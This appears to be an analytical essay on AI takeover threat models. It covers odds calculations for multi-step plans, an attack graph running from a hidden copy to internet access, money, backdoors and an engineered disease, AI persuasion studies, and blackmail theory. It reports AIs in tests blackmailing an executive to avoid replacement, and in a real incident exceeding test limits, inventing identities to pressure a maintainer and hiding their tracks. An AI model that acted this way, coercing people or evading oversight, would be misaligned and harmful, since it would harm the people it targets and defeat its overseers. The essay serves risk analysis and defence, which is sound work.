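All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill off humanity. The odds of a takeover are no easier to determine. Hiltzik reports that Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at RAND, told people to think of extinction forecasts as "prophecies". Cotra is far more worried about AI than most, yet in *Science and speculation* (2026) she has some sympathy with critics who consider such probabilities too unreliable to guide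 policy. The calculation can't establish how likely a takeover is, but it shows which assumptions make a large difference to the result.

The estimated chance that an AI's plan succeeds depends partly on how many steps the plan is divided into. If someone splits the same plan into twelve steps and carelessly gives each a 50% chance, the estimate drops to about 0.02%, although the plan hasn't changed. Multiplication can also make human survival look unlikely. If an AI had an independent 5% chance of taking over each year, people would have only a 36% chance of lasting twenty years.

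The calculation also assumes that there is only one route. With ten independent routes of six steps each, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − (1 − 0.5⁶)¹⁰, or about 15%. That is nearly ten times the chance for a single route, but still far below Christiano's even odds.

The assumption of independence is the least realistic. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver made a similar calculation for Donald Trump. He thought Trump had to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump's win doesn't by itself refute the forecast, since things with a 2% chance do happen. But a candidate who has survived three stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fourth should go up.

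The same is true of an AI. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it greatly outclasses its opponents and succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and a 70% chance that it doesn't and succeeds about 33% of the time. The average for any one step is still 50%, because 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.33 is about 0.5. But the chance that all six steps succeed is 0.3 × 0.9⁶ + 0.7 × 0.33⁶, or about 16%, ten times the original answer. Almost all of that 16% comes from the case in which the AI greatly outclasses its opponents. An AI that succeeds at the first step is more likely to be one that does, so its chance of succeeding at the second is about 64%. If it succeeds at the first five, its chance at the sixth is about 89%.

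With ten such routes, the chance that at least one works is about 31%, barely more than the 30% chance that the AI greatly outclasses us. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* is therefore right to highlight the assumption that takeover would be very easy by many different paths. People who accept that assumption have little reason to worry about particular steps, which will seem formidable to anyone who rejects it.

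Sceptics can reasonably reply that intelligence helps with some tasks more than others. A brilliant AI may be better at recruiting people, but ore will still take as long to cross an ocean, and an army may take years to replace its equipment however good the new machines are. If two of the six steps keep a 50% chance of success whatever the AI's ability, the chance that a single route succeeds falls from 16% to about 5%. These limits therefore make a superintelligence less likely to succeed, unless it can find a route that avoids those steps.

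### A map instead of a story

Any one story of a takeover is improbable, even if takeover itself is not. If an AI had to get through six stages and could choose among three methods at each, there would be 729 possible stories. Even if the AI were certain to win, one picked at random would probably be wrong. Sceptics who show that one scenario after another is unlikely have therefore shown little about how likely a takeover is, and believers add little by writing another scenario.

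Morgan S (2026), in *Attack graphs for AI takeover*, suggests a way round this from computer security: an attack graph, which maps the subgoals an attacker could reach and links each one to those it makes possible. The AI in the post probably starts as a small unmonitored copy running on its own company's computers. It then gets more computing power inside the company, followed by internet access, which lets it get money, steal unpublished research, and plant hidden ways into infrastructure it may later want to disable. To act in the physical world, it must then either persuade some people or hack some machines. Morgan S guesses that the final weapon would be an engineered disease, which is not an ordinary means, but most of the map would look the same if the AI aimed to control an automated army instead.

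This framing separates the AI's skills from the equipment people have already connected to it. An AI already in charge of a large robot army might have to do little more than disable its own off switch, which wouldn't require it to be especially clever. It would need to be much cleverer if people had kept it under heavy controls with no equipment, and Morgan S admits that it is harder to say how it would break out in that case. The intelligence an AI needs to take over is therefore not fixed. This should appeal to sceptics who believe in institutions, because it depends partly on what institutions agree to hand over.

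However, the map doesn't include probabilities. A line from internet access to money means that internet access makes it possible to get money, but the post doesn't estimate how often an attempt would succeed. A map of a hundred nearly hopeless routes would look more frightening than a map of one route that nearly always worked.

The routes may also share a bottleneck. Most of those on Morgan S's map require the AI to stay hidden while it prepares. If the AI had a 10% chance of staying hidden long enough, even a thousand routes that all depended on secrecy could not raise its chance of success above 10%. Security engineers look for such bottlenecks in their own networks because blocking one blocks every route through it. The need for human labour may be another bottleneck. Most machines still need somebody to load, launch or repair them, so until that changes, even an AI that prefers to work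 through machines will have to find people willing to help it.

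## Whether an AI could persuade the people it needs

An AI that needs human helpers has to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. Researchers have run many experiments on how persuasive AIs are. In most of them, a volunteer chats with an AI for about ten minutes, usually about politics, and the researchers check whether the volunteer's opinion has changed. The evidence on these short conversations is now very good, but it is much poorer on the kind of persuasion a takeover would require, which might involve months of contact with somebody who could lose their job.

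### Ten minutes with a stranger

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough of these tests, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Most of them work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. They registered their plans in advance and, between October 2025 and May 2026, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

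In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or a leading AI model, and the researchers did not tell the participant which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

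| Human persuaders | Number | How far they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance. They found the tournament winners by having 1,154 people compete over three weeks and inviting back the best. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours reading up on them and could win up to £1,000. A typical canvasser had already held about ten thousand conversations for various causes. Even so, when the researchers estimated a separate score for every human in the first two experiments, nobody beat the average AI. Of the participants who began by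 opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they made about half as many factual claims again in each conversation, but they moved opinion by only one point more than before, which could easily be chance. Measured against the AIs that took part alongside them, they had trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching and still trailed by 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table compares them with the AIs of all three experiments together.)

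The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

Message for message, the AI argued about as well as a coached champion, and it won by saying more. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Between groups of persuaders, both human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Counting only accurate claims predicted these shifts less well, so false claims seem to have worked too. Participants whose partner got more things wrong were barely more likely to feel that the partner had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues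 don't know why the number of claims matters so much. People may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to contain an argument that a particular listener cares about.

People also seem to resist persuasion less when they think it comes from an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which he and a colleague told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. An AI wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's view on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more likely to be persuaded. In pilot studies, many people had described an AI's opinions as fixed in advance, which would make arguing with it seem pointless.

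Both advantages depend on the AI being open about what it is. Anyone who receives three hundred words of well-informed argument within a second will soon guess that no human typed them. A secret recruiter posing as a person would have to write slowly and would meet more resistance, so on this evidence it would be about as persuasive as a very good human persuader. The AI adviser in the dull scenario is better placed, because its employers know it is an AI and have asked for its advice.

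### From opinions to actions

A takeover requires people to do things, and people who change their opinions don't always change their behaviour. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years competed with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and about 21p more after talking to the AI.

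So the AI was more than three times as effective, but at moving fractions of a pound. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the researchers overstated this result, since decisions about such small sums may be a poor guide to real donations. The canvassers also worked by text, where typing speed matters, rather than face to face.

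Signing a petition is a slightly bigger step, at least for people who value their privacy. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited nearly 15,000 British adults and had AIs try to get them to sign real petitions, with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two studies and by 19.7 in the second.

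The researchers found no correlation between how much a method changed opinions and how many extra signatures it produced. A barrage of facts, which works well for changing opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still worked. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

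That would help an AI looking for helpers, because it need not turn a loyal official into a traitor if it can find one who already has a grievance. Bengio and colleagues had similarly suggested nudging people who were hesitating. But the petition study also tested whether people would make more effort, by letting participants earn extra money for the cause by clicking on the screen up to a hundred times. After talking to the AI they clicked only 2.3 more times on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty was excluded. An AI can evidently get people to do something quick and easy for a cause they like, but nobody has shown that it can get them to do something tedious for it, let alone risk prison.

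The effects also fade. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in their debating experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. When they gave the participants in the charity experiment another pound, those who had talked to the AI did not give detectably more than the others. This matters less to an AI that needs one irreversible act, such as an approved payment, than to one that needs somebody's loyalty for twenty years and would have to keep persuading them.

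### How the evidence built up

AI's lead over humans is recent. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI's messages did not clearly work better when it tailored them to the reader or drew the reader into a discussion. Linch cites a 2024 test by Anthropic and a 2025 review of seven studies, both of which found AIs and humans about equally persuasive. In a 2024 experiment, conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the change was still there two months later. The experiment did not include human persuaders for comparison.

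*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*, describes two larger studies. In one, also published there, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the AI's candidate rose by two or three points on a scale of 0 to 100, and about a third of that effect remained after a month. By comparison, political advertising usually shifts votes by less than one percentage point. The researchers ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. On a Massachusetts ballot question about psychedelic drugs, the effect was above ten points, presumably because fewer people had made up their minds about psychedelics than about Trump.

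The other study, in *Science*, compared 19 AI models on 707 political issues. Special training in persuasion helped more than size did. Each tenfold increase in computing power made a model about 1.6 points more persuasive, so at that rate a thousandfold increase would add less than five points. That doesn't look like enough for mind control, though a superintelligence might find methods that the models in the study never tried.

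Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, points out that tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and background made little difference in the *Science* study. This counts somewhat against takeover stories, which often rely on the AI having detailed personal information about its target. But ten years of someone's email would reveal far more about him than the fact that he is a 45-year-old conservative.

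The best-known experiment on people who had not volunteered ended in scandal. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that the comments earned a delta 17% of the time, or 18% if the AI had first guessed traits such as the poster's age, sex and politics from earlier posts. A version trained to imitate the forum's successful comments earned a delta 9% of the time, and human users earned one 3% of the time. No user voiced a suspicion during the experiment that an AI was writing the comments.

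Linch reports that the AI pretended to be, among others, a rape victim and a counsellor for abuse victims. The users had not consented, and the university gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish.

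The result is less dramatic than it looks. People who post on that forum are asking to have their minds changed. For each comment the AI wrote sixteen drafts, and another AI picked the best. The researchers also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered because the posts had been deleted, leaving 478. Linch nevertheless finds the experiment more realistic than the ethical ones, because an AI attempting a takeover would also behave unethically. This seems right. Simon uses the word "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and most of the experiments tried to test roughly that. Ethics committees, for good reason, rarely let researchers test what an AI could achieve by systematic lying.

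### The missing effect

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found no visible effect of AI persuasion on the American midterm elections of November 2026, though an AI that can out-argue champion debaters ought to be having one by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of the spending, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than the polls had predicted. Tadepalli also looked at secret foreign campaigns that used ChatGPT to influence public opinion. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them reached much of a real audience, and many such campaigns had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

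I would not put much weight on the elections.

The experiments tested conversations with an AI, not advertisements made with one, and a party can do badly for many reasons even if its advertisements work. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, before the current models existed, and we know only about the influence campaigns that somebody caught.

The figures on text messages are more relevant, because text is where AI did so well in the laboratory. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that in a race for the state's supreme court an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and just over 10,000, or roughly 1%, answered. A firm that sells such chatbots gave higher figures in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, saying that between 5% and 10% of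 people reply and that between 10% and 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Even by the firm's figures, at most 2% of the people texted have anything like the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

Tadepalli calls the experiments persuasion on "easy mode", since the participants have signed up to pay attention and probably don't feel strongly about the topic. Simon agrees that being persuasive is the easy part. He cites an estimate that an AI would spend $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. An AI can talk to people for almost nothing, so the saving would be much larger if talking were the main expense of campaigning.

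*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) sorts persuaders into four tiers: the average person, the average professional (such as a salesman making sales), the best humans, and the superhuman. It ranks the AIs of mid-2026 between professionals and the best humans in the laboratory, but only between average people and professionals in the real world. One reason for the lower ranking is that businesses that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the same rate as other offices, whereas programmers, whose work AI does well, have adopted it much faster.

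A superintelligence would be in the top tier by definition, but it's still unclear how much it could achieve. Linch's examples of the most persuasive humans include Bill Clinton, who could not get his health care plan through a Congress that his own party controlled. A superhuman persuader in Linch's sense would be substantially better than Clinton, but it could not control people's minds, and some people would still refuse what it asked.

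### Attention, trust and people who argue back

The people a takeover would need most are often hard to reach. A minister has staff who read the post, and a general doesn't answer texts from strangers. This is a serious obstacle for an AI working from outside, but much less of one for an AI that people choose to consult. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. If the minister's staff use one to summarise the post, its summaries reach the minister.

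The persuaders in the experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's lead might not hold against somebody the listener already knows. An AI could earn trust by giving good advice for years, or it could impersonate someone the listener already trusts. Human criminals did the latter in early 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a single video call with fakes of the company's finance chief and several colleagues. He had been suspicious of the email that came first, but the familiar faces reassured him.

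Nearly all the experiments also leave out opposing arguments. The participant hears one side for ten minutes and then answers questions. Outside the laboratory, a rival campaign replies, probably with an AI of its own, and friends and colleagues give their opinions. An AI recruiting in secret could avoid some of this by getting people to tell nobody, as cults do when they cut members off from their families. But a request for secrecy is a warning sign, and most organisations that handle anything dangerous train their staff to report it.

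### A few people over many months

Tadepalli and Simon are mainly concerned with voters, but a takeover need not involve persuading voters. A reply rate of 1% can be enough, depending on whom the AI needs. If it wants any twenty people to run errands, it can message a million and choose from ten thousand replies, but a 1% chance of a reply is very little use if it needs the one engineer who can approve a change to the software that monitors it.

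Unlike a political campaign, an AI that recruits people secretly also risks being reported. Suppose it approaches people one at a time and has to stop as soon as anyone reports it. If each person agrees with probability *a* and reports it with probability *r*, its chance of finding a recruit before the first report is *a*/(*a* + *r*), however many people ignore the message. If people are as likely to report it as to agree, its chance of getting one recruit is 50%, but its chance of getting five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they are nine times as likely to agree as to report it, its chance of getting five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

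The numbers are invented, and one report would not always stop the AI, since the recipient might not believe it or might blame a human swindler. But for a recruiter who has to stay hidden, the share of people who report matters as much as the share who agree, and the experiments measured only how many agreed. The Reddit study comes closest to measuring how many would report. Nobody voiced suspicion of its AI in four months, though it was only asking people to change their minds. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI should merely nudge people, which would bring *r* close to zero.

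Two cases give a little evidence of how people respond to an AI after longer contact with it. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had spent months testing the company's chatbot LaMDA, became convinced that it was a person, went public and found it a lawyer. Google rejected his claims and dismissed him. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users who had grown fond of it protested. As far as anyone knows, neither AI was trying to recruit supporters. Lemoine's case gives both sides some reason for doubt, because a chatbot that was weak by present standards convinced an insider, who then could not persuade his colleagues.

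### The AI-box games

In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought it would be easy to keep a dangerous AI in a "box", cut off from the world, because its keepers could refuse to let it out. He tried to settle the matter with a game, offering to play the AI in a text chat with another person as the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours and won by not letting the AI out. Yudkowsky could not offer money or any other reward outside the game. He won the first two games, then played three more for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. He never published the conversations.

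These games are weak evidence that a superintelligence could talk its way out of anything, though people still cite them for that. There were only five, a human played the AI, and the gatekeepers were volunteers interested enough in the subject to play. A gatekeeper who gave in lost some money and endangered nobody. Since Yudkowsky kept his arguments secret, we can't rule out that they worked only because it was a game. He might, for instance, have persuaded the gatekeepers that losing would make other people take the danger of AI more seriously. The games do show that at least three people who expected to hold out were wrong, and Yudkowsky's two defeats show that some people can resist him.

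The boxed-AI scenario is also out of date. AI companies now routinely connect their models to the internet, so an AI seldom needs a gatekeeper's permission to contact the outside world.

### Invented colleagues

In July 2026 an AI tried to talk a real person into something without anyone telling it to. This was the clumsy attempt Greenblatt described, and AISI's *Incident Report* gives the details. The institute was testing how well AIs could break into simulated computer networks. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, an AI went beyond the test and took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

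The most serious case was Mythos 5's attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. The AI looked into who maintained the project, then invented several identities to pressure one maintainer. When somebody challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. AISI found no sign that anyone was harmed.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that talk of AI going rogue hides the decisions people made. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried, because AI companies can't prevent this behaviour even though they stand to lose billions from it. Mitchell has a point about the set-up, since some of the tasks contained mistakes that made them look impossible to solve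 by permitted means, and AISI isn't sure whether the AI knew that the people were real. But in some runs the AIs overstepped the limits even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The attempt at persuasion was poor, and one careful volunteer defeated it. Humans have done much better with the same trick by taking their time. From 2021, somebody calling himself Jia Tan contributed useful work to xz, a compression program that many computers rely on. Other accounts, which probably belonged to the same people, complained that the overworked maintainer was too slow and urged him to accept help. He gradually gave Jia Tan control, and in early 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden way into other people's machines. An engineer discovered it within weeks, after noticing that logging in took half a second longer than it should. Jia Tan spent more than two years on the project, whereas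 AISI's AIs did everything between 25 and 28 July. An AI with more time might also have earned trust by doing useful work first.

### An experiment that would settle more

Hackenburg and colleagues want future studies to test speech, repeated conversations and higher stakes. To learn about takeover, researchers would also have to give participants something to protect. Many companies already send their staff fake scam emails to see who falls for them, and a longer version of this test could be quite informative. Researchers could hire several hundred people for three months to do real work under one important rule, such as never approving certain requests without a second signature. Anyone who kept the rule would get an extra month's pay. Participants would agree at the start that someone might try to talk them into breaking the rule, and might lie to them.

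Some participants would then deal with a skilled human persuader, some with an AI that worked openly as their assistant, and some with an AI that posed as a colleague. Participants could talk to one another and ask for advice, as in an ordinary job. The researchers would count how many people broke the rule, how many reported the attempt, and how long each took. They could repeat the experiment with each new generation of AI models.

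If nearly everyone kept the rule and most people reported the attempt within days, sceptics would have much better evidence than the midterms can give them. If the AI did far better as an open assistant than as a fake colleague, that would suggest that the advisers companies already trust deserve more attention than strangers on the internet. We could not infer from a poor result for today's AIs how a superintelligence would do, but a series of results would at least show whether the gap was closing. The experiment would also leave out threats, which an AI could use in real life, because no ethics committee would allow them.

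## Whether blackmail would work for an AI

Researchers can't blackmail volunteers, so they learn about threats from theory, crime and simulations. Much of the theory goes back to Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied how nuclear powers threaten one another.

Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes between taking something and making somebody hand it over. Coercion, unlike force, works only on someone who has something to lose, but some things can't be had without that person's help. A policeman can knock a man out, but to make him walk to jail he needs a hold that hurts until the man starts walking. An AI without a body would usually need people's cooperation too, which may be why blackmail appears in so many takeover stories.

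A blackmailer needs information that would hurt the victim, a believable threat to reveal it, and a demand the victim can meet. He must also give the victim some assurance that meeting the demand will end the matter, because a victim who expects ruin whatever he does has no reason to obey. Takeover stories tend to leave out this assurance.

Blackmail is an odd crime because it is legal to tell a man's wife about his affair but illegal to threaten to tell her unless he pays $100. *Competing Theories of Blackmail* points out that the threat is a crime even if he thinks the price is a bargain. Schelling would say that the threat works only if the price is a bargain in the sense that paying hurts the victim less than refusing.

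### What silence is worth

Suppose exposure would cost the victim *H*, in whatever units he uses to measure a ruined marriage or career. If he refuses, the blackmailer exposes him with probability *p*, so refusing costs him *pH* on average. If he complies, he bears the cost of the demand, *D*, and with probability *q* that ends the matter. Otherwise he faces the same risk as before. Complying therefore costs him *D* + (1 − *q*)*pH*, and he gains by it only if

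*D* < *q* × *p* × *H*.

With *H* = 100, *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5, the limit is 40. Refusing does the victim 80 of harm on average, while complying does him 40 plus the harm of meeting the demand. If the blackmailer makes a second demand, the victim learns something about *q*. If he lowers his estimate of it to 0.2, he should refuse any demand that would do him more than 16 of harm.

An AI attempting a takeover would often want something improper, such as a false signature, and a victim who complied would then have a second secret. Suppose the signature would add 50 to what he would lose if exposed. A victim who thinks ahead will now sign only if the signing itself would lose him less than 20, because he would have 150 to lose if the matter didn't end there. The first favour is the hardest to get, because once he has signed, he has 150 to lose and his limit for the next demand rises to 60 (if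 *q* is still 0.5 and the next favour adds no new secret).

In 1954 the KGB photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain. It used the photographs to blackmail him, and he passed it secret documents until the police arrested him in 1962. The KGB also paid him, so we can't tell how much he did out of fear.

### A promise nobody can enforce

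Both *p* and *q* depend on what the blackmailer will want to do later, and he can't sign a contract about it. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) points out that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits, because nobody would lend to a company they couldn't sue. Criminals have no such way to make their promises believable. A kidnapper may want to release a prisoner who sincerely means to keep quiet, but neither can find a way to guarantee his silence. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to a crime of his own, so that the kidnapper has something to hold over him.

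Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, analysed what happens when a blackmailer cannot commit himself either to carrying out his threat or to dropping it. If carrying it out would leave him worse off, he gets nothing, because the victim knows he won't do it. If he would gain by it, the result depends on whether both sides know when their dealings will end. If they do, the victim won't pay in the last round, since the blackmailer will expose him anyway. Paying in the round before therefore wouldn't protect him either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so he never pays. If there is no known end, the victim may keep paying in instalments, because the blackmailer stays quiet in the hope of further payments.

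A hidden AI would usually lose by exposing a victim, who would then have nothing left to protect and could tell the police everything. This makes its threats less believable. It also can't easily build a reputation for carrying them out, because its victims would have to hear about one another. But an AI that fears the police has good reason to leave an obedient victim alone, which makes its promise of silence more believable. If it passed itself off as an ordinary criminal, it would have less to fear, so its threats would be more believable and its promises less so.

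### What human victims do

The best evidence on how people respond to blackmail comes from sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. Many victims are children. The NCJTC, an American centre that trains police, puts reports of financial sextortion at 137 a day in 2025, up 37% on 2024.

Many blackmail victims pay. Thorn, an organisation that fights the sexual exploitation of children, studied reports to the American tip line for such crimes. Of the reports that described what had happened to the victim, 38% showed a payment, and 27% of those who had paid said the extortion continued. In a survey summarised by Fight the New Drug, an anti-pornography group, nearly two-thirds of victims did what the blackmailer wanted, and the threats continued for 64% of them. *Sextortion*, a review of the research, also found that giving in often led to further demands.

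Yet blackmailers seldom carry out their threats. ConnectSafely's *Sextortion Prevention for Teens* reports that about one in six victims had their images or information shared. In the survey, the figure was 20% for victims who knew the blackmailer only online and 38% for those who had met them in person.

With *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.36 in the formula, a victim with 100 to lose should refuse any demand above about 7. This estimate is rough, because the 20% includes people who paid, and those who refused may have run a higher risk. Victims evidently don't calculate like this, and a frightened fourteen-year-old can't know that the stranger is probably bluffing. So blackmail seems to work better than the formula implies, at least on people who are alone and panicking.

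Most victims also keep quiet. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion and Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, and one in five teenagers said they had experienced sextortion. That would be roughly four million Americans, but the tip line received a little over 80,000 sextortion reports in 2025. Among those in the earlier survey who had not told family or friends, 84% gave shame or embarrassment as a reason. According to Thorn's *2025 Youth Perspectives on Online Safety* (2026), many young people now ask AI chatbots for advice after a sexual experience online. This may well help them, but it would also help a blackmailer who controlled the chatbot.

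These figures may not apply to officials and engineers. The blackmailers mostly want money or more images, and they choose victims who have nobody they dare to tell. An adult with a lawyer can behave differently. In 2009 a television producer demanded $2 million from the talk-show host David Letterman to keep quiet about Letterman's affairs with women on his staff. Letterman went to the prosecutor, had his lawyer hand over a dud cheque, and then told his audience about the affairs and the blackmail. He kept his show after the producer went to jail.

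Confession works because it replaces the blackmailer's version of events with the victim's own and makes further demands pointless. Confessing would have been much harder for Vassall, who could have gone to prison for what he admitted. A society can therefore protect its officials from blackmail by punishing fewer private acts. Governments also ask applicants for secret work about their debts and affairs, partly because a blackmailer can't do much with a secret the employer already knows.

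### A few victims or a great many

If 5% of victims report the threat and each decides independently, the chance that ten victims all stay silent is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a hundred victims it is 0.6%, and for a thousand it is practically zero. On average the first report would come from the twentieth victim. An AI that has to stay hidden can therefore blackmail far fewer people than it could chat with.

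Sextortion gangs can blackmail thousands of people because they don't need to hide. Many of them work from Nigeria and Ivory Coast, out of easy reach of the victims' police, and tens of thousands of reports a year have not stopped them. An AI could pose as another gang, and one more report would attract little attention. But the disguise would work only while the AI made the same demands as a gang. If an engineer at a power station told his employer that a blackmailer wanted him to change the control software, the report would go to people whose job is to find out why. So an AI might raise a lot of money by blackmailing thousands of people, but it would have to rely on a handful of them to get control of anything important.

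Institutions can make that handful harder to coerce. Schelling noticed that many familiar rules do this, whatever their original purpose. Watchmen who work in random pairs are harder to threaten or bribe. If a time lock prevents a bank manager from opening the vault, robbers gain nothing by threatening him. A secret ballot protects voters because they can't prove how they voted, even if they want to. Suppose an AI could coerce any one official 40% of the time. Requiring signatures from two officials who decide independently would cut its chance of success to 16%, and there would be two people who might report the threat.

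An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. This sounds cruel to the victims, but in the formula it makes complying less attractive. It could backfire, because anyone who had already paid would have one more thing to hide. An employer worried about blackmail might do better to promise that nobody who promptly reports a threat will lose their job over the secret.

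### What an AI could add

A human blackmailer has to know whose secrets to look for. After the energy company Enron collapsed, American regulators published its internal email. The collection that researchers still use contains about half a million messages from some 150 people. An AI could read all of it in an afternoon and list everyone who had something to hide, along with the people they were hiding it from. It could also judge how much each person would put up with and demand slightly less than that. If it learned a student's secret, it could wait twenty years and use it when she was a minister.

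An AI might not even need a real secret to blackmail someone, because it could fake one. Thorn (2025) found that 6% of teenagers said someone had made fake nude images of them, and blackmailers already use such images. But fakes also make real secrets less useful for blackmail. Once everybody knows that a machine can produce a convincing photograph or email, a minister whose real emails leak can say they are fake, and some people will believe her. So an AI that relied heavily on forgery would gradually weaken its own threats, though too late to help its first victims.

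Intelligence also doesn't let an AI guarantee that a secret will stay secret if the victim complies. The AI can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a file, and somebody else may have stolen the same file. In 2015 hackers threatened to publish the customer records of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, unless its owner closed it. The owner refused, and the hackers published the records. Other criminals then wrote to customers demanding money to keep quiet, but paying one of them achieved little because anybody could download the list.

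Blackmailed people also make poor helpers, because they have every reason to do the minimum and lie about the rest. An AI would have more trouble checking what they did in a locked room than what they did on a computer. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus argues that human folly only ever helps the machine in takeover stories. In his view, people are unpredictable, sometimes to the point of harming themselves, and those who serve a mastermind often mislead him. He blames the failure of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly on informants and officials who told Vladimir Putin what he wanted to hear. Elkus accepts that none of this refutes the takeover scenarios.

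### Sixteen AIs and an affair

Researchers know much more about whether AIs would attempt blackmail than about whether it would work. In June 2025 Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described an experiment in which 16 leading AI models each took charge of a fictional company's email, with orders to promote American interests. Each model learned from the messages that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, would replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals. It also learned that Kyle was married and having an affair, though nobody suggested that it should threaten him.

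The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80% and GPT-4o 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did, though a small change to the wording raised its rate to 12%. When the replacement had the same goals as the AI, Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle 86% of the time, but GPT-4.1 stopped. No model blackmailed him when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals. A direct order not to use people's private affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's rate, but only to 37%.

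An obvious objection is that the researchers had closed off the AI's other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the board was out of reach, and that anyone who took over from Kyle would do the same. The researchers had also kept rewriting the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave more often. Anthropic concedes all this, and adds that placing the affair so close to the shutdown may have encouraged the AI to use it. We therefore can't infer from the rates how often an AI in a real office would try blackmail. They are more informative about an AI with no other way out, and a hostile AI about to lose its computers might be in that position.

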